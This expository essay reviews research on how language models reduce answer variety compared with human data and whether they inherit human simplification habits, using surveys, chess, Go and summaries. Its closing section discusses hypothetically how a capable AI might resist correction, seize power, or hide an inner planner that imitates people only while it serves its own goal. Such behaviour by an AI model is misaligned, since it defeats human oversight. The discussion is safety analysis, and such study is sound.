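The averages are identical, but 60% of the residents have strong opinions and none of the model's answers express one. The variance is 2.6 for the residents and 0.2 for the model.

Two other measures work even when answers have no natural order. The total variation distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the residents' distribution, which is 0.6 here. The collision probability is the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same. It equals the sum of the squares of each answer's share, so it is 0.24 for the residents and 0.66 for the model.

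### Simulated survey samples

This question began to matter in practice when researchers started using models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a persona, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, ask it to answer as that person, and repeat this with many personas. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023) helped popularise the method. According to a summary in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026), the simulated answers in that work correlated with those of matching groups of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of US demographic groups. They found a substantial mismatch, which remained even when they steered a model towards a particular group.

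Both results can be true, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences. If support for a policy is 45%, 50% and 55% in three groups, and a model puts it at 10%, 50% and 90%, the correlation is perfect.

Newer models still misrepresent groups. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. They add in their overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the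 survey's average answer. Depending on the topic, the models shrank or exaggerated the differences between groups.

All these errors could arise if a model always gives the answer that most people like the persona would give. If 60% of younger people and 40% of older people support a policy, every younger persona supports it and every older one opposes it, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. The model is 40 points off for each group, whereas assigning both groups the average of 50% would be 10 points off. If 70% of younger people and 60% of older people support another policy, every persona supports it, so the 10-point gap disappears and support looks universal.

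Researchers may encourage models to give the most common answer too often if they judge a simulation by how often it predicts individual answers. When 60% of a group says yes, a model that always says yes predicts 60% of its members correctly. A model that says yes at random 60% of the time matches the group's split but predicts only 52% of members correctly (0.6² + 0.4²). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the match to the overall distribution.

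A simulation can also get each question right separately and still be wrong about how the answers go together, such as how many people want both lower taxes and more public spending. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that simulated respondents reproduce these correlations poorly, with answers that were too consistent in some studies. In one study, a statistical method that used no language model did as well as the best simulated respondents. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that leading models improved substantially when given people's actual answers from the same survey.

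### Describing a distribution without being able to draw from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested a more basic ability by asking GPT-4o 200 times to output one option according to stated probabilities. When all options should have been equally likely, it gave the same one in over 94% of calls. It did no better with unequal probabilities. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always gave A. After they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model evidently used the probabilities, but only to identify the more likely option.

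GPT-4o also favoured certain numbers when no distribution was specified. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

A higher sampling temperature can't fix this. For some targets, the log-odds of the model's most likely output over its second most likely exceeded 14, while a 70–30 split requires log-odds of 0.85. Temperature divides the log-odds, so producing that split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed at most 2.

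When the researchers instead asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, the average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one draw at a time. The prompt had stated the distribution, though, so the model needed to do little more than repeat it.

Survey questions are a harder test because they require knowledge of what people think. On 100 questions from Pew surveys, the average distance between the answers of 100 personas and the public's answers was 0.46. Asking GPT-4o directly for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance to 0.22. Part of this advantage may come from published polls in the training data, so it could be smaller for questions nobody has asked before.

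In a smaller test, the researchers put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of the question-persona combinations the answer never changed. A persona defined by six traits, such as age, income and party, stands for everyone who shares them, and those people disagree, so its answers should vary more than one person's would. Jang and colleagues got more variety by shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between personas, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also became more like the real ones, so the change added more than random noise.

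Post-training makes the problem worse. The table shows the average distance from five target distributions for three base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew from 0.24 to 0.32 with supervised fine-tuning, to 0.41 with preference training and to 0.44 with training on checkable tasks. More training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen given ordinary pre-training on trillions more word fragments stayed at 0.17. RLHF can't be the only cause either, because Mistral's developers describe their model as fine-tuned without it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) warns that low variety in a model's answers does not show that RLHF caused it. The base models were already unreliable,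 as each failed on both of the uneven five-option targets.

### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues report that human data can restore the missing variety. They divided a model's collision probability by people's, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. In the street example, the ratio is 0.66/0.24, or 2.75.

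The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with two to four billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closest to 1. They then fine-tuned each model on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. For the model that started closest to 1, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering.

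With enough data, imitation training brings a model's distribution of answers, q, close to people's, p. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the variety of the answers must then be similar too:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where C is the collision probability and KL is the same divergence as in the RLHF formula, here between people's answers and the model's. If training brings the divergence down to 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

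A model trained on little data can show too little variety or too much. Suppose people split 50–50 on a question and two training runs learn splits of 60–40 and 40–60. The runs are right on average, but in each one the chance that two answers match (the collision probability) is 0.52 instead of 0.50, so random error gives models too little variety. A model that starts out spreading its answers too evenly has too much variety, which can outweigh the effect of random error.

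The researchers did find excess variety when they compared models' Python programs with people's accepted solutions to the same problems. Before fine-tuning, the structure of programs varied less than people's for two Gemma models and more for two Qwen models. The ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training on people's solutions moved it closer to 1 for all four models. Some of the extra variety may have consisted of mistakes, because the human programs had all solved the problem, whereas the models' programs only had to be syntactically valid.

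A model can match the population's variety and still give the wrong answers. If 60% of people say yes and a model says yes 40% of the time, the ratio is exactly 1. The remedy also requires real answers from the population, which researchers who simulate surveys hope to avoid collecting.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models resemble each other, in addition to each varying too little. If models differed from each other, people who used different ones would still get different answers. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

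Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, followed by many less common comparisons. In a set of answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers were highly concentrated, but on one idea rather than two. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

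They also object to the standard of comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* scored pairs of answers for similarity and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But two metaphors about time resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe do, even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20–32% passed the similarity threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

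Neither study collected answers from people. "Time is a river" is an old human comparison, and without knowing how many people would choose it, we can't tell whether the models amplified a human cliché or only repeated it.

On other tasks, models differ a great deal. Huang and colleagues asked nine open models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices soon settled over repeated calls, but the models disagreed with one another. Llama models of different sizes rarely named the same five most likely destinations. In the random-number test, five other instruction-tuned families also each had a favourite number between 1 and 100, but the favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. A model can therefore lack variety and still give different answers from other models. When models do agree, they can still share errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*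 cites a study of six survey simulators in which agreement between models hid such errors.

### Elias and the lighthouse

A habit shared by many models can come from a small amount of data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and just over half contained a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

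The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its model OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The words were rare in the pre-training text. In the post-training data, 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one of them. "Elias" appeared 52.7 times per million words in the post-training stories, 2.7 times in the novels, and 2,428 times in the stories the four models wrote.

Post-training data is therefore the most likely source, but Hamilton and Mimno acknowledge that frequency alone can't explain why the words came to dominate. They counted 3,053 stories containing the words but did not retrain the model without them. They speculate that training favours these stories because many of the others contain copyrighted characters or adult content. The share of stories with the words did rise, from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement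 learning. However, the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each comparison, so we can't tell whether raters or AI judges chose stories with these words over stories without them.

The wording of the request may also matter. Much of the post-training fiction, including fan fiction, has a definite subject, while the request "Write a story" doesn't specify one. Suppose only 1,000 of the 78,958 stories answered such an open request, and 500 of those featured a lighthouse. A model that faithfully copied these 1,000 stories would put a lighthouse in half the stories it wrote for open requests, even though lighthouses appeared in under 1% of its training stories.

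Deleting the stories might change models' favourite names without making their choices more varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested 20 models on 44,782 stories and found that banning the most common names made the models repeat new ones, much as GPT-4o moved from 42 to 37. The tendency to repeat names has a broader cause, even if a small dataset determines which names a model repeats. A more effective method had the model propose several sets of names with probabilities, then favoured names that had been rare so far. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

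### When models learn from model-written text

Model-written text also enters the training data of later models, so habits like this can spread from one model to another. About three-quarters of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it.

Skobelev and colleagues cite research showing that repeated training on model output removes rare cases. Chance alone can remove them. Suppose each model exactly copies the frequencies in N texts and then writes N texts for the next model. An answer that 1% of people give has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 texts, and once absent it can't return. On average, the chance that two texts from the same model differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each round, so variety is lost slowly when N is large.

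Variety disappears much faster if each model also makes common outputs more common. In the earlier example of two jokes, cubing the probabilities turned a 60–40 split into 77–23. Suppose the next model learns from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output, and its probabilities are then cubed too. The table shows how often each model tells the more popular joke.

| Human share of later models' data | First model | Second model | Third model | Eventually |
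|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 77% | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| 90% | 77% | 81% | 81% | 82% |

Human text keeps the second joke from disappearing, but when only half the training text is human, the model still rarely produces it. The joke makes up 21% of that training data, so the model has plenty of examples, and the exaggeration is the only reason the joke is rare. Fine-tuning on people's own jokes, as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey answers, should make it common again.

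## Whether learned systems seek simplicity as people do

Simplification-seeking means acting to make a problem or environment less complex and more predictable, sometimes giving something up to do so. For example, people keep their keys in one place so that they never have to search for them. This differs from a model narrowing its own output, as when it keeps telling the same joke. Models trained on human behaviour might learn to seek simplification, but a system that never saw human data could also develop the habit if simplifying helped it succeed.

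### A useful step towards almost any goal

Kaj Sotala's blog post *Simplifying the environment* (2016) proposes that simplifying one's surroundings is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a goal, such as gathering resources, that helps with nearly any other goal. An environment is harder to predict when more of its parts interact. If ten objects in a room can each be in either of two places, there are 1,024 possible arrangements. Fixing the places of five objects leaves 32, so planning takes less computation.

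Sotala gives several human examples. People buy insurance even when they know it costs more than it pays out on average. They put up buildings that keep the indoor climate steady, and many dislike change even when it would probably benefit them. Programmers hide the details of lower-level code behind abstractions so that they have fewer things to think about.

The post builds on a 1995 suggestion by Hammond, Converse and Grass that AI systems could stabilise their environments to make them easier to reason about. They described how people do this. Someone who always puts their glasses back on the same shelf doesn't have to look for them, and someone who eats at the same time every day can easily plan around dinner. People also keep supplies in stock, combine errands into routines and reuse familiar plans. One of the three always flew to conferences as late as possible and left late on the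 last day, a plan that didn't require knowing the conference schedule.

Having an opponent can reverse the incentive to seek simplicity. Sotala notes that losing Go players sometimes complicate the game on purpose, hoping the other player will make a mistake.

A reader of the post objected that risk aversion explains insurance and the dislike of change. Losing $10,000 hurts most people more than gaining $10,000 helps them, so paying a little to avoid a large loss can make sense even if it doesn't make life simpler. The reader also suggested that habits merely save effort, which would make simplifying one part of a general drive for efficiency. Sotala called these good points.

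The point about efficiency is compatible with the proposal, since the original reason for simplifying was to save computation. The point about risk is more serious, because the two explanations can predict different behaviour. A person who dislikes risk should accept a complicated contract that guarantees an income, while a person who wants simplicity might prefer a simple contract that leaves some risk.

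### What people simplify, and what they don't

The word "simplify" covers at least four kinds of behaviour, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| What becomes simpler | Example | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Keeping every tool in a fixed place | Time spent tidying |
| A choice | Comparing phones by price alone | Missing a better phone |
| An explanation | Blaming one illness for two symptoms | Overlooking a second illness |
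| A text | Leaving a study's limits out of a summary | Readers apply the result too widely |

Simplifying one thing can complicate another. For example, a layer of abstraction reduces what a programmer has to think about but adds code to the program.

Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease that causes both affects 1 person in 1,000. Two unrelated diseases cause one symptom each, and each affects 5% of people. The chance of having both of these diseases is 0.05², or 1 in 400, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, review earlier experiments in which people who knew how common each disease was still tended to prefer the single disease. It took strong evidence to overcome this preference, although people did choose the pair when researchers told them it was more likely.

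In four experiments, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people care about how many causes an explanation leaves unexplained, not how many it contains. For example, tiredness and weight loss could come from insomnia and a poor appetite that arose separately, or from depression that caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but only one is unexplained, and people tend to prefer such explanations. Committing to a simple but unlikely explanation also distorted people's memory of what they had observed.

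*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* disputes the usual interpretation of people's preference for explanations with fewer causes. In its studies, the preference disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation in a more accessible way, or when participants had seen several similar problems. The number of causes had not changed, so people may prefer explanations that are easy to process, however many causes they contain.

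Oprea (2022), in *Simplicity Equivalents*, tested whether people's mistakes in valuing lotteries depend on risk. People valued lotteries and also riskless payments described in an equally complicated way. For example, a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, and its riskless counterpart pays exactly 10% of $25. With both, people overvalued gains when the percentage was small and undervalued them when it was large, and did the opposite with losses. This pattern was 97% as strong without risk as with it. Even when they could not lose money, people gave too much weight to the negative parts of a payment, about 66% as strongly as in lotteries.

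Complexity can therefore produce behaviour that looks like an attitude to risk, which weakens the reader's objection. But this doesn't show that people seek simple options, because they sometimes overvalued the complicated payments.

Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing models of complexity aversion*, re-analysed choices between lotteries with different numbers of outcomes. They compared models in which people calculate each lottery's value and mark it down for complexity with models in which people draw on a set of rules of thumb. For most participants, the rule-of-thumb models fitted the data and predicted new choices better. These people seem to have simplified how they decided, which is different from choosing the simpler lottery.

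When people try to improve something, they often make it more complex. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments in which people tended to look for things to add and so missed better solutions that removed something. They missed these solutions more often when they had other demands on their attention, and less often when the task included a reminder that they could remove things. Adams and colleagues explain that people consider only a few promising ideas because searching through all of them would take too much effort. Simplifying the search in this way can leave people with a more complicated result.

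A model trained on human data could therefore inherit both a preference for simple explanations and a habit of adding parts to things. Researchers have to ask separately, for each kind of simplification, whether models seek it as people do.

### Grandmasters and chess engines

Chess games can be used to measure how long players tolerate a complicated situation. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compares 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 tournament games between the engines Stockfish and Leela. It treats each position as a network whose links connect pieces to the pieces they attack or defend and to the empty squares they control.

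They defined tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records these links. It measures how quickly the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If every link counts once, two pieces connected only to each other have a tension of 1, and four pieces all connected to one another have a tension of 3. A mistake in a dense network can affect many other pieces, so high tension makes a position harder to handle.

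In both groups, tension rose during the opening, stayed high for roughly the next 15 moves by each side, and then fell. Tension peaked higher in the human games but then fell faster. Grandmasters captured a piece on 20.2% of moves and the engines on 13.0%. Part of that gap may come from the engines' longer games, since no chess game can contain more than 30 captures. But game length alone can't explain why the engines also tended to have more pieces left at the same stage of the game.

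Cerioli and colleagues attribute the human peak to memorised openings. Grandmasters study complicated positions in advance and steer towards them, then simplify once they have to calculate for themselves. Consistent with this account, the peak was higher among higher-rated human players but slightly lower among versions of Stockfish that searched further ahead.

Both people and engines simplified positions once one side was winning. In decisive games, tension peaked soon after one player first had an advantage worth a pawn, then declined. The leading player has a good reason to exchange pieces then, because it leaves the opponent fewer chances to recover. Tension fell especially fast in human games that ended in draws, so some grandmasters may have been playing for a safe draw out of caution about the result rather than a liking for simple positions.

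Limited calculation is a plausible cause of the remaining difference. People with higher ratings sustained more tension over a game, as did people with more time to think and versions of Stockfish that searched further ahead. However, weak players may lose tension without wanting to, because they blunder and the opponent takes their pieces. In the study's simulations, a very simple version of Stockfish produced less tension against random moves than against itself. High tension is not always a sign of skill either. Random moves on both sides produced the most tension, because neither player captured pieces with any purpose.

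The engines were also far stronger than the grandmasters, so Cerioli and colleagues tried to compare players of equal strength. They limited Stockfish to looking one to five half-moves ahead, and it still sustained more tension than human players of similar estimated strength. They call the strength estimates coarse because they came from earlier studies with different conditions. The simulated games also generally started from grandmaster openings, which weaker human players would seldom reach.

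The study shows a difference between human players and two engines, but neither engine was built to copy people, so it doesn't test whether people pass the habit on to models. A model trained on human games might simplify as early as people do. The researchers mention one such model, Maia, which was trained to predict human moves, but they didn't test it.

### Giving up points in Go

In Go, players surround territory and the higher score wins. One of Sotala's examples was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program. According to Sotala, it gave up points to simplify the game and make the rest easier to calculate. People had offered this as the reason AlphaGo often won by narrow margins. When the same reader asked whether anyone had seen AlphaGo do this, Sotala admitted to having no source good enough to cite formally.

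A program could learn such behaviour from its reward alone. Programs like AlphaGo receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose the final margin after a certain move follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of winning is then

P(margin > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The program should choose the move with the highest ratio of μ to σ, even if another move has a higher average score.

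| Situation | Move | Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Quiet | +3 | 2 | 93% |
| Ahead | Sharp | +5 | 6 | 80% |
| Behind | Quiet | −3 | 2 | 7% |
| Behind | Sharp | −5 | 6 | 20% |

When the program is ahead, the quiet move lowers its average margin by two points but raises its chance of winning from 80% to 93%. When it is behind, the sharp move also lowers the average margin by two points but raises the chance of winning from 7% to 20%. If both moves led to an average margin of zero, each would win half the time regardless of the spread. A reward for winning therefore produces cautious play when the program is ahead and risky play when it is behind, much like the human players who complicate games they are losing. A program rewarded for its average score would choose the sharp move when ahead and the quiet move when behind.

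The calculation concerns the spread of results, which can be wide in a simple position that depends on one uncertain fight and narrow in a complicated position that is safely won. A program that favors a narrow spread will simplify only if simpler positions are more predictable for it, for instance because it makes fewer mistakes in them.

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a Go program to maximise its score through 1.4 million games against itself on a small nine-by-nine board. It then lost 14 of 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. Several of these losses came from balanced positions where the program could have won narrowly but played for a larger margin.

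This is roughly what the argument predicts for a program rewarded for points, and Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that the training scheme may have caused it. But the program was also weaker than a similar one trained on wins and losses, so it may instead have misjudged how risky its attacks were. Including the score in the reward doesn't always cause this problem. KataGo, a successful program, combines the chance of winning with a measure of the final margin.

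It is still unclear whether AlphaGo's point-losing moves made its wins more secure. In some of its games against itself, the winning side let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point over roughly the last 20 moves, when the result was no longer in doubt. Two moves that are both certain to win earn the same reward, so training did not teach AlphaGo to keep the extra points. These late moves show indifference to the margin rather than a trade of points for safety. Researchers could test whether an earlier move reduced risk by playing out the game many times after that move and after the highest-scoring alternative, then comparing the chance of winning and the spread of margins.

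On either account, the program did not need to learn the behaviour from people. Leela Zero, an open-source program that learned Go without human games, also plays moves that lose points. Of the three possible reasons why models resemble people, the pressure of the task is enough to explain this resemblance.

### Adding instead of removing

Language models may not pick up every human shortcut. People usually ignore cases in which a statement is true only because there is nothing for it to apply to. For example, "All of Ann's boats are blue" is technically true if Ann has no boats. In *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026) gave models a first sentence that forced them to consider such an empty case, then checked whether they also considered one for a second sentence. The results suggest that these models may not share the human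 shortcut.

The habit of adding things has been easier to find in models. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) gave models that are now several generations old a series of small problems. In one, the model had to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four equal, using as few pieces as possible. Adding a brick to the shorter tower works as well as removing one from the taller. Among valid answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo added a brick 76% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always did, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time.

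Other tasks also gave mixed results. Asked to improve a soup that already had 30 ingredients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added ingredients without removing any in 93% of its answers. But when given a ham and cheese sandwich with banana in it, the model nearly always just removed the banana. When the models edited their own summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo made them shorter 98% of the time, while Mistral 7B made them longer 59% of the time. Santagata and De Nobili had models turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. The models overwhelmingly chose "abba" over "bb", but "abba" is a familiar word and looks more like a palindrome, so this is weak evidence of a general preference for adding. The researchers did not give people the same tasks, so the results can't show that the models amplify a human tendency to add.

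*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on two tasks, making a pattern of filled and empty boxes symmetrical and editing a summary of a news article. In the first study, 57% of people's answers added something, compared with 71% of GPT-4's. In the second, the figures were 54% for people and 96% for GPT-4o.

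The researchers also varied which solution took less work. For half of the answers, adding and removing were equally easy, and for the other half removing was easier. These are the shares of answers that added something in the second study:

| Task | Who answered | Equally easy | Removing easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | People | 69.1% | 40.3% |
| Boxes | GPT-4o | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Summary | People | 62.5% | 49.6% |
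| Summary | GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.1% |

People added less when removing took less work. GPT-4o adjusted only slightly in the summary task and not at all in the box task. GPT-4 did the opposite of people in both tasks, adding more often when removing took less work.

Both models often failed to solve the problems, so their answers may not reflect a preference. GPT-4 produced almost no symmetrical patterns. GPT-4o did better when it drew the finished grid, getting 61% to 73% of the patterns right. It added boxes in 95% of its correct answers, while people did so in 47% of theirs, so its mistakes don't explain the gap. However, Uhler and colleagues note that the patterns started with unequal numbers of filled and empty boxes, which may have favoured adding.

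Human text is a plausible source of the habit. Winter, Fischer and colleagues found in *More is better* that English is biased towards addition. Words such as "add" and "more" are more frequent than "subtract" and "less", and verbs of improvement are more closely associated with adding than with removing. Uhler and colleagues report that the same study also found GPT-3 more likely to continue a sentence about changing something with "adding" than with "removing". In their own summary task, replacing "change" with "improve" in the instructions made both GPT-4o and people add more often.

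If the people who wrote the training text resemble the participants, copying alone can't explain GPT-4o's 96%. Low-temperature sampling can't explain it either, since the researchers used a temperature of 1. Raters' preference for longer answers might have encouraged the model to lengthen summaries, but it would hardly affect what the model did with the boxes, because an instruction to fill a box is as long as an instruction to empty one.

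The model may also have stopped at the first change that seemed to work, which is how Adams and colleagues explain the human habit. If so, the cause would be a limited search shared by people and models, and a model that compared several solutions before answering should add less. Nobody has shown that the design of the networks favours adding. Llama is built on the same general principles as the other models, so its answer to the Lego problem makes a universal cause unlikely.

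### Science summaries that claim too much

A summary has to omit some details, but it can mislead readers if it omits the limits of a finding. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that dropped information about who was studied, changed "was" to "is", or turned a result into a recommendation.

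One abstract reported that dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of them on other treatments. A Llama model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary is easier to read, but it omits the doses and the length of the trial, and it makes a broad claim about safety.

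Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The next table shows how often the models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models worse. No Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew such conclusions in 40% of its summaries, so the test may have missed a moderate tendency to overgeneralize.

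Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for a journal's readers. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. If experts drew such conclusions in 20% of their summaries, the models would do so in about 55%. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect, so writers can be brief without overgeneralising.

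The experts may be the wrong baseline for judging what models inherit, though. They were writing for other doctors, while models also learn from news stories and press releases, whose writers have more reason to exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite evidence that scientists often overgeneralise in their own papers. A model that summarised like an average science journalist could overgeneralise much more than the experts without amplifying the tendency in its training text.

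They suggest that ratings may contribute too, because people may give higher marks to confident, widely applicable answers than to careful, heavily qualified ones. This is plausible, but they did not study raters. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) raises the related concern that people who pick the summary they prefer overall may reward fluent writing even if it leaves out too much. However, *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that people clearly disliked unqualified general statements in science reporting, while ChatGPT-5 preferred them. The models in that study also rated such statements higher than laypeople or experts did. If raters share the public's dislike, their choices should discourage sweeping claims, at least when raters notice them.

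For the models tested at both settings, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, so the most likely wording was often the careful one. These models differ from a chess model whose most likely move is a popular mistake.

Task pressure is also an incomplete explanation, because models performing the same task differ greatly. Post-training could cause these differences. Researchers could check this by taking saved copies of one open model from successive stages of training and having each summarise the same abstracts.

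These summaries are simpler in only one sense, and they may not be easier to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short model-written summaries can be harder to read than the abstracts they summarise. A summary can also get every fact right and still claim too much. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries of clinical oncology literature*, model-written scientific summaries scored 88.9% for faithfulness, compared with 61.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts. However, the test looked for unsupported facts and did not check for overly broad conclusions. The two groups also came from different datasets, and the human writers may have lost marks for adding useful background. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human writers often do this on purpose, and evaluations that treat all outside information as an error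 put them at a disadvantage.

### A test with matched chess networks

No study has yet tested whether a model learned from people to simplify its surroundings. Chess would be a good place to try, because researchers could train two networks of the same design, one to predict moves in human games and the other through self-play, and compare how often each exchanges pieces when it doesn't have to. The earlier comparison of Maia with Leela can't be used to answer the question, because it counted all captures together and the programs differed in strength.

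To match the networks' strength, the researchers could save copies of the self-play network throughout training and pick one that wins as often as it loses against the human-trained network. Weakening a finished engine with random moves would be a mistake, because random moves themselves change the tension of a game. Both networks should choose moves at a temperature of 1, so that sampling doesn't exaggerate a mild preference for exchanges.

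The test positions should come from the middle of the game, so that memorised openings don't matter. Neither side should be ahead, since a winning player has good reason to exchange pieces. In each position, a strong engine should rate an even exchange and the best alternative as equally good. Human players of the same strength might exchange pieces in 50% of these positions. If the human-trained network also does so in 50% and the self-play network in 35%, the human-trained network probably learned to exchange more often from the human games. If both networks exchange in 50%, the cause is more likely to be the game itself or the networks' shared design. Researchers could separate these two causes by repeating the test with a different network design and by checking whether the networks exchange less when allowed to search ahead.

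Researchers could test this further by training two networks on human games, one on players who often exchange pieces and the other on equally strong players who rarely do. If the habit passes through the data, the first network should exchange pieces more often.

The researchers would still have to separate a preference for simplicity from risk aversion. They could have a strong engine play many games from the position after each exchange and from the position after its alternative, then keep only the pairs of positions with the same proportions of wins, draws and losses. The exchange would then leave fewer pieces to think about without making the result any safer, so risk aversion could not explain why a network preferred it.

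## What human training data implies about more capable systems

People can usually notice and correct the faults that current models learn from human data, such as flattery or summaries that overgeneralize. A much more capable system might be able to stop people from correcting it. Researchers disagree about whether learning from people would keep such a system's behavior within the range of human behavior.

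### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person. Since imitation training pushes a model to become indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who expects a catastrophe should explain carefully how that training would fail.

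Perhaps nobody has controlled humanity only because nobody could, in which case history doesn't show what people would do if they had the chance. A perfect copy of one person would share that person's limits, but developers could run it faster or run thousands of copies. A model can also outperform everyone it learned from, as some chess models do. As systems become more capable, weakness stops limiting the harm they can do, and only human motives keep them safe. Those motives would probably stop most people from causing human extinction, but they don't rule out seizing power.

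### Planners inside imitators

Several objections to the argument concern planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, points out that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process that produced them, including planning.

A model might plan only because it imitates people who plan. When it predicts the moves of a mediocre chess player, it looks for the moves such a player would find, so its plans have that player's aims and limits. Or a model might contain a planner with its own goal, which imitates people because accurate imitation serves that goal. The two models would behave alike until something else served the planner's goal better, and then only the first would keep imitating people. Real models may fall between these extremes. Early language models planned more readily when imitating a person who plans than when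 given a prediction task that required planning, which suggests that their planning came from imitation.

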